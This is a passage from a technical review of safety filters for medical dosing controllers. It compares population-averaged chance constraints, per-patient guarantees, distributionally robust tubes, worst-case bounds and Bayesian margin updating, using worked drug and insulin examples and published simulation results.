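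A joint constraint suits a treatment with a clear start and end, such as an operation. The closest test with a learned policy comes from chemical engineering. In *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to run a fermentation and required every limit to hold throughout the batch with a stated probability. They tightened the limits during training according to their learned model's uncertainty, and tuned the amount of tightening by repeated simulation. The policy met the joint constraint in simulation despite its imperfect model. No filter checked the actions after the policy chose them, and the study involved no patients.

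Joint constraints have drawbacks for long treatments. With normal noise, any fixed hourly risk eventually adds up to near certainty, so a joint guarantee for someone who takes insulin for life must be limited to a set period. A joint constraint also treats a day with one slightly low reading the same as a day with six hours of severe hypoglycaemia, and after the first breach, further breaches do not count. This is one way the best policy can come to depend on the patient's whole history, a possibility that *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) points out. For insulin, it therefore makes sense to use a joint constraint for severe events and to limit the share of time spent in mild ones.

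### An average over patients

Suppose 97% of patients have the usual retention factor of 0.8, and the other 3% clear the drug slowly and have a factor of 0.88. The designer leaves the slow clearers out of the confidence region and builds a 98% tube for noise alone. By the product rule, the limit then holds with probability at least 0.97 × 0.98, or 95.06%. With feedback, the margin is 1.19 mg/L and the tightened limit is 8.81 mg/L.

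Now hold every patient's plan at 8.81 mg/L. Typical patients exceed 10 mg/L in 2% of hours. In a slow-clearing patient, the pump's feedback removes some of the excess, but the level still settles around an average of 10.49 mg/L. It is above the limit about 79% of the time, or 19 hours a day. The rate for the whole population is

0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 79% = 4.3%

The 95% guarantee holds even though 3% of patients account for more than half of all the hours above the limit. It would still hold if the slow clearers were above the limit every hour of the day, because the product rule does not restrict what happens to patients outside the confidence region.

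Each patient's retention factor stays the same while the noise takes a new value every hour, so these failures do not average out over time. Over a week, a typical patient spends about 3 hours above the limit and a slow clearer about 133. As treatment continues, each person's share of time above the limit approaches either 2% or 79%, rather than the population's 4.3%.

In their car experiment, Wabersich and colleagues estimated the parameters from data on the car they were going to control, so the probability expressed their doubt about that one car. When a patient model comes from a population study, the probability in the same formula is a proportion of people, and the designer who sets it is in effect choosing what share of them to leave unprotected.

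One repair is to require the stated probability for each patient separately:

P(x(k) ≤ 10 | a) ≥ 95% for every retention factor a up to 0.88

The vertical bar means "given", so the probability now covers only the noise. Arcari, Iannelli and colleagues build a controller with this kind of guarantee in *Stochastic MPC with robustness to bounded parametric uncertainty* (2022). They assume the true parameters lie in a known, bounded set and plan with a tube that contains the nominal state for every parameter value in that set. For the noise, they use a covariance matrix at least as large as the one any of these values would produce. They tested the controller on a small numerical example and on heating in a simulated building, without a learned policy.

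In the running example, this guarantee lowers the highest steady plan from 9.05 to 7.55 mg/L. The noise margin rises only from 0.95 to 1.01, so most of the reduction allows for the drug that accumulates in patients who clear it slowly. Requiring the guarantee to hold for each patient and for a whole day at once lowers the plan further, to 6.92 mg/L.

A guarantee for each subgroup costs less if clinicians can identify the groups before treatment:

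P(x(k) ≤ 10 | group g) ≥ 95% for every group g

If a kidney test reveals who clears the drug slowly, typical patients can keep their plan of 9.05 mg/L. Slow clearers can have their own model and a plan of 8.99 mg/L, which they reach on 1.08 mg/L per hour instead of 1.81. Calafiore notes that if the errors depend on characteristics that the model omits, the certificate has to be updated or made conditional on them. The main difficulty is collecting the data. Certifying his tube for slow clearers alone would take 90 of them, and because they make up 3% of the population, researchers would have to screen about 3,000 people to find that many. Even then, the guarantee would average over differences within the group.

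### A forecast from the start of treatment

The controller of Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, carries the nominal state forward just as the filter does, and its chance constraint makes the starting point explicit:

P(x(k) ≤ 10 | x(0)) ≥ 95%

The probability is conditional on x(0), the state at the start of treatment, and not on the latest reading.

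For a typical patient whose plan stays at 8.81 mg/L, the level exceeds 10 mg/L in 2% of hours over the whole treatment. The chance of exceeding the limit an hour from now is 12% if the latest reading is exactly 10, but less than 0.1% if it is 8. The guarantee covers only the average of all such situations, while a nurse at the bedside wants to know the risk in the present one.

A reading is also evidence about the patient. In the population with 3% slow clearers, a reading above 10 after the level has settled raises the probability that the patient is a slow clearer from 3% to 55%. A second such reading six hours later raises it to about 98%. By then the original 95% no longer applies to this patient, but the filter keeps using the same margin because it is not designed to update it.

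The alternative is to make the probability conditional on the latest reading:

P(x(k+1) ≤ 10 | x(k)) ≥ 98%

In the running example, the filter then chooses each dose so that the predicted level an hour later is at most 8.97 mg/L. A typical patient's risk is at most 2% in every hour, whatever the last reading was. The change helps slow clearers even more, because each prediction starts from the real level and the model's errors can build up for only an hour. Their time above the limit falls from 79% to 31%.

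Hewing and colleagues nevertheless conditioned the probability on the starting state, because conditioning on the current state can make a controller overly cautious or leave it without a solution. In the running example, the controller would have no solution after a reading above 11.2 mg/L, since even a dose of zero leaves the predicted level above 8.97 mg/L.

Köhler, Geuss and Zeilinger (2023), in *On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees*, compared the two approaches for noise with a known maximum. Their version with the current state treats the next step as probabilistic and every later step as a worst case, so that a solution always exists. They simulated both controllers 1,000 times on a system in which noise and control take many steps to affect the limited variable, and found that either approach can be the more cautious one:

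| Task | Probability conditional on | Breaches allowed | Breaches observed | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a target near the limit | Starting state | 30% | 27% | cost 1.00 |
| Hold a target near the limit | Current state | 30% | 0% | cost 1.20 |
| Stay as close to the limit as possible | Starting state | 10% | 9.5% | average distance 0.0171 |
| Stay as close to the limit as possible | Current state | 10% | 0.005% | average distance 0.0006 |

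On the first task, using the current state left nearly all of the permitted risk unused. One step's noise hardly moves the constrained variable in this system, so almost all the uncertainty falls in later steps, where the controller assumes the worst case. Insulin dosing probably has the same problem, because a disturbance in the last five minutes has barely begun to change the glucose level. On the second task, the controller that used the current state stayed closer to the limit yet breached it far less often, because it could exploit every favourable disturbance.

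Köhler and colleagues also propose a compromise that resets the guarantee every M steps. It treats the first M steps probabilistically and assumes the worst case for the rest. For a drug, M could match the time a dose takes to act. On both tasks, the compromise's results fell between those of the other two controllers. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Initial State and Variance Interpolation* (2023), the controller can instead adopt the measured state partly or completely, and the guarantee holds from any moment when it adopts the measurement completely. None of these controllers allows for errors in the patient's parameters, so none would completely remove the excess risk for a patient who clears the drug slowly.

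### When the assumed distribution is wrong

Wabersich and colleagues leave the user to choose the distributions for the parameters and the noise, and say that this requires careful model selection. Small mistakes in this choice can matter a great deal for a patient population, because the risk rises steeply with the retention factor. The table shows this rise when the plan stays at 8.81 mg/L, the tightened limit from the 98% noise tube.

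| Retention factor | Half-life (hours) | Share of hours above 10 mg/L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 2% |
| 0.82 | 3.5 | 8% |
| 0.84 | 4.0 | 24% |
| 0.86 | 4.6 | 51% |
| 0.88 | 5.4 | 79% |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 95% |

The stated probability may not hold for a subgroup missing from the study. Trials often exclude people with kidney disease, and a small study can miss a rare group by chance. If 3% of patients clear the drug slowly, a study of 50 has a 22% chance of including none of them. The designer would then believe that the 98% tube protects everyone. In a general ward where 3% are slow clearers, the limit would hold in 95.7% of hours. In a kidney ward where 20% are, it would hold in only 83%, with the same filter and drug.

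The guarantee of about 90% for the tightened limit of 7.45 mg/L depends on 95% of patients having a retention factor of 0.88 or less. Suppose retention factors are normally distributed around 0.8, but their real spread is 50% larger than assumed. The share of patients above 10 mg/L more than half the time then rises from 0.4% to 4%. Across the whole population, the share of hours above 10 mg/L rises from about 1% to 5%, which is still within the guarantee. An audit of the population figure would therefore miss the increase in patients with a persistent overdose.

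The proof of the product rule assumes that the parameters stay constant during treatment, so it does not cover a patient who starts as a typical case and moves down the table as their kidneys fail. *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty* (2019) allows the parameters to change but needs a bound on how fast. Its controller plans with a set of possible values for each future step and updates the set after each measurement. If the retention factor could rise by 0.01 an hour, a plan for someone who is now at 0.80 would have to allow for values up to 0.88 eight hours ahead. With a slow drug and a long horizon, this allowance could take up most of the margin.

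A *distributionally robust* chance constraint protects against some of these mistakes. It requires the stated probability under every distribution in a chosen collection, called the *ambiguity set*:

P(x(k) ≤ 10) ≥ 1 − ε for every noise distribution in the ambiguity set

Sun, Cescon and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets*, apply this to the noise, in a controller that carries the nominal state forward as the filter does. Their set contains distributions of any shape whose mean and variance are close enough to the assumed ones. For a single variable, the distance between two distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ is

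√((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²)

and the set contains everything within a radius ρ of the assumed values. They enforce a stricter requirement than the chance constraint, based on *conditional value-at-risk*. This is the average outcome in the worst fraction ε of cases, so it also limits how large the breaches are. The resulting margin is

√((1 − ε)/ε)·σ_e + ρ_e/√ε

Here σ_e is the standard deviation of the accumulated error under the assumed noise, and ρ_e is the radius after errors have accumulated. With a feedback gain of −0.3, ρ_e is twice ρ in the running example.

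If ρ is 0.1 mg/L, the noise could have a mean of 0.1 mg/L instead of zero, or a standard deviation of 0.6 mg/L instead of 0.5. The margin for 95% rises from 0.95 to 3.41 mg/L, which leaves a tightened limit of 6.59 mg/L. Dropping the assumption that the noise is normally distributed accounts for 1.57 mg/L of the increase, and allowing for errors in the mean and variance accounts for the other 0.89 mg/L.

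Sun and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated drone flying into the corner between a wall and a floor, with a steady wind pushing it towards both. The requirement was conditional value-at-risk at the 20% level. In the case that they report in most detail, the real noise was at the edge of the ambiguity set:

| Controller | Highest breach rate | Extra cost | Met the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
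| Assumed mean and variance | 14% | none | no |
| Larger variance only | 9.2% | 0.7% | unclear |
| Distributionally robust | 0.45% | 17.4% | yes |
| True mean and variance | 3.2% | 1.1% | yes |

Even the ordinary controller kept its breach rate below 20%, so it met the plain chance constraint despite using the wrong statistics. It failed the requirement on the average outcome in the worst fifth of cases. Enlarging only the variance did not reliably meet that requirement, because the wind pushed in the same direction at every step. A slow-clearing patient presents the same problem, since the error is a persistent shift rather than a wider scatter. The controller that knew the true mean and variance met the requirement with almost no extra cost, so most of the 17.4% increase came from not knowing them.

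The robust guarantee holds for each distribution in the set separately. It therefore covers an individual whose noise has a mean of 0.1 mg/L every hour, which a guarantee averaged over a population would not. It does not cover a slow-clearing patient at 8 mg/L, whose model error is 0.64 mg/L every hour, more than six times the radius. The designer has to choose the radius, and Sun and colleagues leave how to choose it from data to future work. Their proof also requires noise that is independent from one step to the next.

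Other researchers measure closeness by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* (2026) uses this distance to build its ambiguity set, and cites statistical results under which a set around recorded data contains the true distribution with high probability. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) shows that, with one version of this distance and when noise is bounded, the constraint reduces to linear inequalities that ordinary planning software can handle.

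A Wasserstein set over retention factors instead of noise could include a subgroup that the designer had missed. Changing a population of typical patients into one with 3% slow clearers moves 3% of the probability by 0.08, an average of 0.0024 per patient, so even a small set would contain the changed population. This would protect the population's 95% against an error in the assumed mix, but it would not protect the slow clearers, because a population with 3% of them already meets the 95% constraint while they spend 79% of their time above the limit. Protecting them requires a guarantee conditional on the patient or the subgroup.

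### The case for a population guarantee

Medicine already relies on population risk. Regulators approve a drug when trials show that its benefits outweigh its harms across the patients studied, and they accept that some people will have serious side effects. A dosing filter that kept 95.7% of patient-hours within the limit could clearly improve on current care, even if it served some patients badly. For a new patient about whom nothing is known, 95.7% is also the right probability of being within the limit in any one hour after the level has settled. A hospital could reasonably use such figures to compare two filters for the same patients.

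Requiring protection for every patient can also do harm. In the running example, it lowers every typical patient's plan to 7.55 mg/L. This hardly matters if the drug works well at 7 mg/L, but it leaves these patients undertreated if the drug needs 8 mg/L. In Yousefi and colleagues' propofol study, protecting every simulated patient at once left most of them inadequately anaesthetised.

A drug approval trial counts harms in real patients, whereas the filter's 95% is calculated from an assumed distribution, so it deserves the same trust only after someone has measured how often the limit is violated in practice. Prescribing information often gives different doses for people with kidney disease, and the American Diabetes Association likewise sets a stricter target for older adults. A filter's guarantee should carry a warning about any known high-risk group, as an approved drug normally would.

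Whether a population guarantee is enough depends mainly on whether the patients it fails can be found in time. In the running example they can, because two high readings six hours apart identify a slow clearer with near certainty, and a clinician can then lower the dose. If the first high level causes permanent damage, or if nobody measures the level, the clinician can't correct the dose in time. The filter then needs a guarantee that holds for each patient from the first dose, even if that means undertreating most patients.

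## Tubes that assume worst-case bounds on the patient

A designer can avoid choosing a probability by assuming that every parameter and disturbance stays within known bounds. The tube then contains the real state at every hour for every patient within those bounds, whatever the distribution or correlation of the noise. But the designer has to plan for the largest disturbance arriving in the same direction every hour.

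In the running example, suppose no retention factor exceeds 0.88 and the noise never exceeds 1 mg/L (two standard deviations). Each hour, the model error then adds at most 0.8 mg/L and the noise at most 1. With a feedback gain of −0.3, the total error never exceeds 3.6 mg/L, because 0.5 × 3.6 + 0.8 + 1 = 3.6. The tightened limit is therefore 6.4 mg/L, compared with 7.45 for the probabilistic tube. The feedback can also subtract up to 0.3 × 3.6 from the dose, so the planned dose must be at least 1.08 mg/L per hour. That minimum dose holds the nominal level at 5.4, so a steady plan can only lie between 5.4 and 6.4 mg/L.

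If the designer sets the noise bound at three standard deviations instead, the tightened limit falls to 5.4 mg/L. Even the smallest planned dose then holds the level at 6.9 mg/L, so no steady plan meets the limit.

Two insulin controllers from 2026 use hard bounds of this kind. Both choose the dose themselves rather than checking one proposed by a learned policy, and their developers tested them only in simulation.

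### Earlier work on change within one patient

Insulin researchers turned to fixed bounds partly because one person's response to insulin keeps changing. *Robust tube-based predictive control of blood glucose concentration in type 1 diabetes* (Kirchsteiger and del Re, 2013) added several sources of within-patient variation to a widely used metabolic model and controlled it with a tube-based predictive controller, which replans a sequence of doses at every step. On one virtual patient, the tube reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia and needed no more computation during treatment than an ordinary predictive controller.

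Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues (2022), in *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, bound how long insulin stays active. They cite evidence that insulin absorption varies by 10–30% within a person and 20–50% between people. Their safety layer calculates the insulin on board that standard therapy would produce if the time constant of insulin action were up to 30% above or below its estimate. The layer takes its limit from the resulting upper and lower curves. When insulin on board exceeds the limit, the layer multiplies the main controller's dose by a factor between 0 and 1.

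The layer chooses the limit by rules based on glucose, its trend, and the estimated mismatch between patient and model. It uses the lower curve when the mismatch suggests glucose will fall and the upper curve when it suggests a rise. The layer removes the limit if glucose is between 140 and 180 mg/dL and rising ever faster, and the mismatch is also growing.

Villa-Tamayo and colleagues simulated ten virtual adults for 36 hours, ten times each. The table gives means or medians, depending on the distribution.

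| Safety layer | Time in range | Below 70 mg/dL | Above 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 13.7% | 2.4% |
| Always the midpoint of the two curves | 61.9% | 5.8% | 32.5% |
| Limit chosen by the rules | 92.7% | 0% | 6.3% |

Most of the benefit came from adjusting how strict the limit was, since a limit that never adapted did more harm than good overall. The simulations did not test the 30% interval, because they varied insulin sensitivity and two parameters of glucose production and regulation over the day, but not the time constant that the interval covers. The layer also has no safety proof, and proving safety would not be easy for rules that sometimes remove the limit.

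### From estimator confidence to an insulin margin

*A robust tube-based MPC approach for safer insulin dosing* (Licini, Santos and colleagues, 2026) builds a full tube into the controller of an artificial pancreas. The controller plans six hours ahead in five-minute steps, using a linear model with five states: blood glucose, insulin under the skin, insulin in the blood, carbohydrate in the stomach, and carbohydrate in the gut. The sensor measures only glucose, so a Kalman filter estimates the other states by weighing the model's prediction against each new reading. The filter also estimates a slowly changing offset between the model and the patient.

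The controller turns the filter's uncertainty into a margin as follows:

1. The filter assumes normally distributed model noise and sensor noise, each with a known covariance.
2. For each type of noise, the controller draws a box that should contain it with 95% probability at any one step, and divides the 5% risk equally among the faces of the box. Sensor noise has one dimension and two faces, so its box extends 1.96 standard deviations each way. Model noise has five dimensions and ten faces, so its box extends 2.58.
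3. The controller treats both boxes as hard limits. It calculates the largest error that could ever build up between the real and estimated states, and between the estimated and planned states.
4. The tube is the sum of these two errors. The controller tightens the limits on glucose, insulin on board and dose accordingly.

Step 3 treats a 95% probability as a certainty. The method comes from *Output Feedback Stochastic MPC with Hard Input Constraints* (Joa, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli, 2023), which keeps the probability in its theorem. If the controller has a valid plan now, it has one at the next step with probability at least 1 − p_f, and throughout a task of T steps with probability at least (1 − p_f)^(T−1). With a 5% risk per step, the guaranteed minimum over six hours (T = 72) is only 0.95⁷¹, or about 3%.

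That figure is a lower bound, and the real probability can be far higher. In a numerical example, Joa and colleagues allowed their system to break its limits in 5% of steps, and it did so in 0.0004%. Licini and colleagues prove no theorem of either kind. They restart each plan from the latest estimate, so the usual proof that a feasible plan at one step guarantees one at the next does not apply. They took the noise covariances from an earlier controller, so the boxes are not guaranteed to be wide enough when a patient reports a meal at half its real size.

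The controller targets a zone of 90 to 120 mg/dL instead of a single value. At each step it chooses a steady glucose level for the plan to reach. A level outside the zone is penalized by its squared distance from the zone, multiplied by 10⁹ if it is below and 10⁶ if it is above, so settling 1 mg/dL too low is penalized as much as settling about 32 mg/dL too high. Along the way, predicted glucose must stay between 60 and 300 mg/dL, with both limits tightened by the tube. Glucose could therefore spend some time below 70 mg/dL even if the guarantee held perfectly.

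As in the running example, the tube raised the minimum planned dose above zero. Licini and colleagues allowed planned doses below this minimum for a small penalty, because giving less insulin is the cautious choice. This is reasonable as protection against hypoglycaemia, but with lower planned doses the pump cannot always subtract the full correction, so the patient's state may leave the tube.

They tested the controller on ten virtual adults in the UVA/Padova simulator for seven days, with insulin sensitivity changing over the day. The carbohydrate count given to the controller was 50% too high or too low at every meal. The comparison controller was identical except that it did not tighten the limits.

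| Median result | Without tightening | With the tube |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 86.1% | 87.9% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Below 54 mg/dL | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 11.6% | 12.1% |
| Insulin per day | 44.9 units | 44.8 units |

The tube cut the median time below 70 by about 23 minutes a day with almost no drawback. Since total insulin hardly changed, the gain probably came from better timing. Some patients still had low glucose; the upper quartile of time below 70 was 0.9%. Licini and colleagues report that severe hypoglycaemia disappeared across the whole group, but they publish only medians and quartiles, which could be zero even if one or two of the ten patients had severe episodes.

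### The Glycemic Safety Tube

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, prove that their controller keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL at all times, under stated conditions. The controller calculates each dose from a formula in a few microseconds and never has to solve an optimisation problem. The proof uses the Bergman model, where G and I now stand for deviations from the resting values G_b and I_b. As before, insulin action X builds up at a rate P₃·I and fades at a rate P₂·X. The equation for glucose takes a new form, and a third equation describes insulin in the blood:

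dG/dt = −S·G − X·(G + G_b) + D

dI/dt = −n·(I + I_b) + u/V

D is the glucose arriving from meals. S is the rate at which glucose returns to its resting value without extra insulin, n is the rate at which the body clears insulin, and V is the volume through which insulin spreads. Singh and colleagues assume known ranges for S, P₂, P₃ and n, and a known maximum for D. The pump delivers insulin straight into the blood, so the model has no delay from absorption under the skin.

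The controller has three nested stages. Each uses a function Ψ that is 0 for inputs of 0 or less, rises smoothly for inputs between 0 and 1, and is 1 for inputs of 1 or more.

1. *Glucose.* The controller requests an insulin action X_ref = κ₁·Ψ(e_G), where e_G runs from −1 at the lower glucose limit to 1 at the upper one. It requests nothing until glucose passes the midpoint of 125 mg/dL, and requests the maximum κ₁ at 180.
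2. *Insulin action.* To produce that action, it requests an insulin level I_ref = κ₂·Ψ((X_ref − X̂)/ρ_X).
3. *Pump.* To reach that level, it sets the infusion rate u = u_max·Ψ((I_ref − Î)/ρ_I).

X̂ and Î are estimates from an extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear models. The *funnels* ρ_X and ρ_I are the largest tracking errors allowed at each moment. Each narrows from a starting width p to a final width q.

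The theorem holds under six conditions. Δ_X and Δ_I are the largest estimation errors. R_X and R_I combine the fastest change in each request with allowances for the narrowing of the funnel and changes in the estimation error.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (κ₁ − p_X − Δ_X)·(G_max + G_b) > D_max | At the upper limit, insulin removes glucose faster than the largest meal adds it |
| −S_min·G_min > (p_X + Δ_X)·(G_min + G_b) | At the lower limit, natural recovery is stronger than any leftover insulin action |
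| P₃,min·(κ₂ − p_I − Δ_I) − P₂,max·(κ₁ − q_X + Δ_X) > R_X | Insulin action can rise as fast as the request |
| P₂,min·(q_X − Δ_X) − P₃,max·(p_I + Δ_I) > R_X | Insulin action can fall as fast as the request |
| u_max/V − n_max·(κ₂ − q_I + Δ_I + I_b) > R_I | The pump can raise the insulin level fast enough |
| n_min·(q_I − Δ_I + I_b) > R_I | With the pump off, the body clears insulin fast enough |

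If these conditions hold and the patient starts inside the glucose limits and both funnels, then by the theorem glucose stays within its limits forever and the pump never exceeds its maximum rate. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose glucose reaches 180 for the first time. The controller is then requesting κ₁, and the funnel keeps the real insulin action at or above κ₁ − p_X − Δ_X. By the first condition, glucose must be falling, so it cannot have just risen to 180. Similar arguments cover the lower limit and the edges of the funnels.

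In simulations of the Bergman model, glucose stayed in range for three days with ten unannounced meals, both in a typical patient and in one three times as sensitive to insulin. A conventional linear predictive controller also kept glucose in range in both patients, though no theorem guaranteed it would. Singh and colleagues then ran 300 Monte Carlo simulations, randomly varying S, P₂ and P₃ by up to 30%, resting values by 10%, meal times by up to an hour, and meal sizes by up to 20 grams. Glucose again stayed in range in every simulation.

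The results were worse on a 13-state simulator based on UVA/Padova. Six virtual patients spent an average of 99.65% of the time in range while fasting and 93.4% with three meals totalling 140 grams of carbohydrate. None went below 70 mg/dL, but with meals all six went above 180, for 18 minutes to 2.5 hours a day. Singh and colleagues describe this as a deliberate stress test and say extending the theorem to the larger model is an open problem. Real patients also absorb insulin slowly from under the skin, so this test is the better guide to what would happen in practice.

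### What the theorem assumes about sensors and meals

The theorem assumes that the Kalman filter's error never exceeds the bounds Δ_X and Δ_I, which are three standard deviations of that error. If the error is normal, it exceeds three standard deviations 0.27% of the time, or about 0.8 times a day with a reading every five minutes.

The filter's own standard deviation is also likely to be too small. The filter predicts with average parameters and leaves out meals, so its estimates can be wrong in the same direction for hours after the patient eats. In the simulations in *Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties* (Paoletti, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the controller kept glucose between 70 and 200 mg/dL about 44% of the time with an extended Kalman filter that assumed an average meal. It did so more than 94% of the time with an estimator that also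 inferred the meals.

Real sensor errors last for hours or days too. Vettoretti, Battocchio and colleagues (2019), in *Development of an Error Model for a Factory-Calibrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensor*, analysed 79 ten-day recordings from people with type 1 diabetes. To model the error, they needed a delay, a calibration error that drifts over the ten days, and noise correlated from one reading to the next. A filter built for independent noise will understate the uncertainty in its estimates when used with such a sensor.

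None of the six conditions includes error in measured glucose, because the proof assumes that the first stage receives the true value. If the sensor reads 165 when glucose is 180, e_G is 0.73 instead of 1. The controller then requests less than κ₁, and the argument for the upper limit fails. The lower limit is less sensitive to this error, because when glucose is 70, the sensor would have to read above 125 before the controller requested any insulin action.

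The designer also has to specify the largest possible meal. With the paper's typical parameters and no estimation error, each 1 mg/dL per minute added to the assumed maximum rate of glucose from food requires about 12 mU per minute more pump capacity.

The conditions also conflict. In a patient with a resting glucose of 80 mg/dL, the second condition forces p_X + Δ_X below 0.004 per minute. The fourth then limits the change in X_ref each minute to less than 0.0001 per minute. But a meal that adds 4 mg/dL per minute requires κ₁ to be above 0.022, so X_ref would take at least 3.7 hours to rise from zero to its maximum. Without any insulin action, that meal would raise glucose from 125 to 180 mg/dL in about half an hour. Singh and colleagues do not report κ₁, κ₂, the funnel widths or D_max, so readers cannot check whether the simulated controller met the conditions. It seems doubtful that it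 did, and if it did not, its good results do not confirm the theorem.

### Hard bounds compared with chance constraints

A hard bound requires only the extremes, not the probability distribution needed for a chance constraint. But extremes are hard to estimate from data, and meals have no natural maximum. Paoletti and colleagues estimated their worst-case bounds on meals statistically, from a dietary survey. Their method guarantees coverage only with a chosen probability and confidence, and they set both at 80%.

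A worst-case theorem guarantees nothing outside its assumed bounds. When simulated meals stayed within the bounds, Paoletti and colleagues' controller kept glucose in range 97.7% of the time, compared with 69.4% for a controller that ignored meals. When every meal was three to four standard deviations from the expected one, just outside the bounds, their controller kept glucose in range 84.2% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the other. The two tests used different meal distributions, so the bounds may not explain the whole drop. Nearly all the time out of range was above the range, with only 0.3% below.

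A disturbance outside the bounds does not always cause harm. In the running example, normal noise exceeds the upper two-standard-deviation bound about once every two days. With a tube that covers only noise, the tightened limit for a typical patient is 8 mg/L. If the plan holds steady at that limit, the patient's level exceeds 10 mg/L only about once in 3,800 hours. The tube leaves room for the worst noise within the bounds every hour, so it can absorb an occasional larger error. However, the planned level of 8 mg/L is lower than the 9.05 mg/L that a 95% chance constraint allows.

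### Filtering a learned policy with hard bounds

To turn Licini's controller into a safety filter, engineers would keep its tightened limits but replace its zone objective with the distance between the proposed and delivered doses. The zone objective pulls glucose towards 90–120 mg/dL. Without it, a learned policy could keep glucose close to the lower limit of 60, so the reported time below 70 would not apply to the filter. Engineers would also need a backup plan for steps at which the optimisation has no solution.

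The Glycemic Safety Tube calculates its dose directly instead of correcting a proposed one, but its proof depends on the pump's behaviour only at the edges of the innermost funnel, where the pump must run at its maximum rate or stop. A learned policy could choose the dose between those edges, with the formula taking over before the insulin level reached either one. Because the theorem also guarantees that glucose stays below the upper limit, this filter would sometimes have to give more insulin than the policy proposed, which would be dangerous if the sensor were reading too high.

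Villa-Tamayo's layer modifies another controller's doses, so a learned policy could replace that controller without any redesign. The layer would still limit only insulin on board, and it scales doses down instead of projecting them onto a safe set.

*Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) extends Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter to systems with uncertain parameters. Each backup plan must satisfy every limit for all parameters and disturbances within the bounds. Didier and colleagues tested the extended filter on simulated chains of masses, springs and dampers, not on patients.

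Their filter starts each plan from the latest measurement, which can make hard bounds much less restrictive. In the running example with noise of at most 1 mg/L, such a filter can accept a dose u whenever 0.88x + u + 1 ≤ 10. Stopping the pump is always a valid backup plan, because even from 10 mg/L the next level is at most 9.8. A policy that always gives the largest permitted dose then holds a typical patient at an average of 8.3 mg/L, well above the 6.4 allowed by the fixed tube. If the noise is actually normal, it can exceed 1 mg/L, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic. It still applies to each patient separately, and any patient with a retention factor up to 0.88 exceeds 10 mg/L in at most about 2.3% of hours.

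A wide enough noise bound leaves this filter with no plan for any patient. At three standard deviations, or 1.5 mg/L, the worst-case noise would eventually push a patient who clears the drug slowly over the limit even with the pump off, so the safe set is empty.

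## Setting the margin from the patient's own data

Most of the margin in the running example covers uncertainty about the patient's retention factor. The tightened limit is 7.45 mg/L if the factor can be as high as 0.88, but 9.05 mg/L if the factor is known and the margin only has to cover noise. Each reading during treatment gives some information about the patient, so a filter can start with a wide margin and narrow it later. It can do this by updating the patient model, or by keeping the model and measuring how wrong its forecasts have been.

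### Updating the retention factor

Bayesian updating combines what the designer assumed before treatment with what the readings show. Suppose retention factors in the population are normally distributed around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.049, so that 95% of patients have a factor of 0.88 or less. Each hour of treatment then gives an estimate of this patient's own factor:

r = (x(k+1) − u(k)) / x(k)

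Its standard deviation is 0.5/x(k), because the same noise matters less when the level is high. The update weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance:

new precision = old precision + x(k)²/0.25

new mean = (old precision · old mean + x(k)²/0.25 · r) / new precision

Suppose the level is 7 mg/L and the pump adds 1.4, which would keep a typical patient at 7. The next reading is 7.7, so r is (7.7 − 1.4)/7, or 0.9. The old precision is 423 and the new reading adds 196, so the mean moves about a third of the way towards 0.9, to 0.83. The standard deviation falls to 0.040, but the 95% upper bound on the factor rises from 0.88 to 0.90 because this patient now looks more likely to clear the drug slowly.

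If the readings keep matching those of a typical patient on average, the bound falls. The table assumes that the level stays near 7 mg/L and the feedback gain is −0.3.

| Hours of readings | 95% upper bound on retention factor | Margin (mg/L) | Tightened limit (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.880 | 2.55 | 7.45 |
| 1 | 0.866 | 2.27 | 7.73 |
| 6 | 0.841 | 1.77 | 8.23 |
| 24 | 0.823 | 1.41 | 8.59 |

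Slow clearers also benefit, because the filter can allow a higher level once its model closely matches the patient. After six hours, the estimate for a patient with a true factor of 0.88 averages 0.86, and the tightened limit is 8.08 mg/L. The filter would hold the level there by giving 1.14 mg/L per hour, compared with 1.65 for a typical patient at 8.23.

The 95% now refers to everyone in the assumed population who would have produced the same readings as this patient. A wrong population distribution still distorts the bound, but less as treatment goes on. After six hours, the patient's own readings carry nearly three quarters of the weight.

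After many readings, the upper bound responds slowly if the patient changes. Suppose that after 24 hours of typical readings, failing kidneys raise the factor from 0.8 to 0.88. Six hours later, the bound is still only 0.836, and it would take about 12 days to reach 0.88. The usual remedy is to discount old readings. If the filter multiplies the old precision by 0.9 every hour, the bound reaches 0.88 about seven hours after the change. The drawback is that the tightened limit for a typical patient never rises above 8.31 mg/L, however long the treatment lasts.

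### Running several models in parallel

Propofol's effect on the BIS is nonlinear, so the simple update above does not apply. Aubouin-Pairault and colleagues instead run 45 extended Kalman filters side by side, each with a different patient model. The models differ in the steepness of the Hill curve and in the half-effect levels of propofol and remifentanil, an opioid painkiller given with propofol. All 45 use the same equations for how the drugs spread through the body.

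To choose among the models, the controller takes each filter's estimate from a minute ago and predicts the BIS from then until now. It adds up the squared errors, weighting recent ones more, and switches models only if another model's total is lower by a set amount. A predictive controller then plans the infusions with the chosen model.

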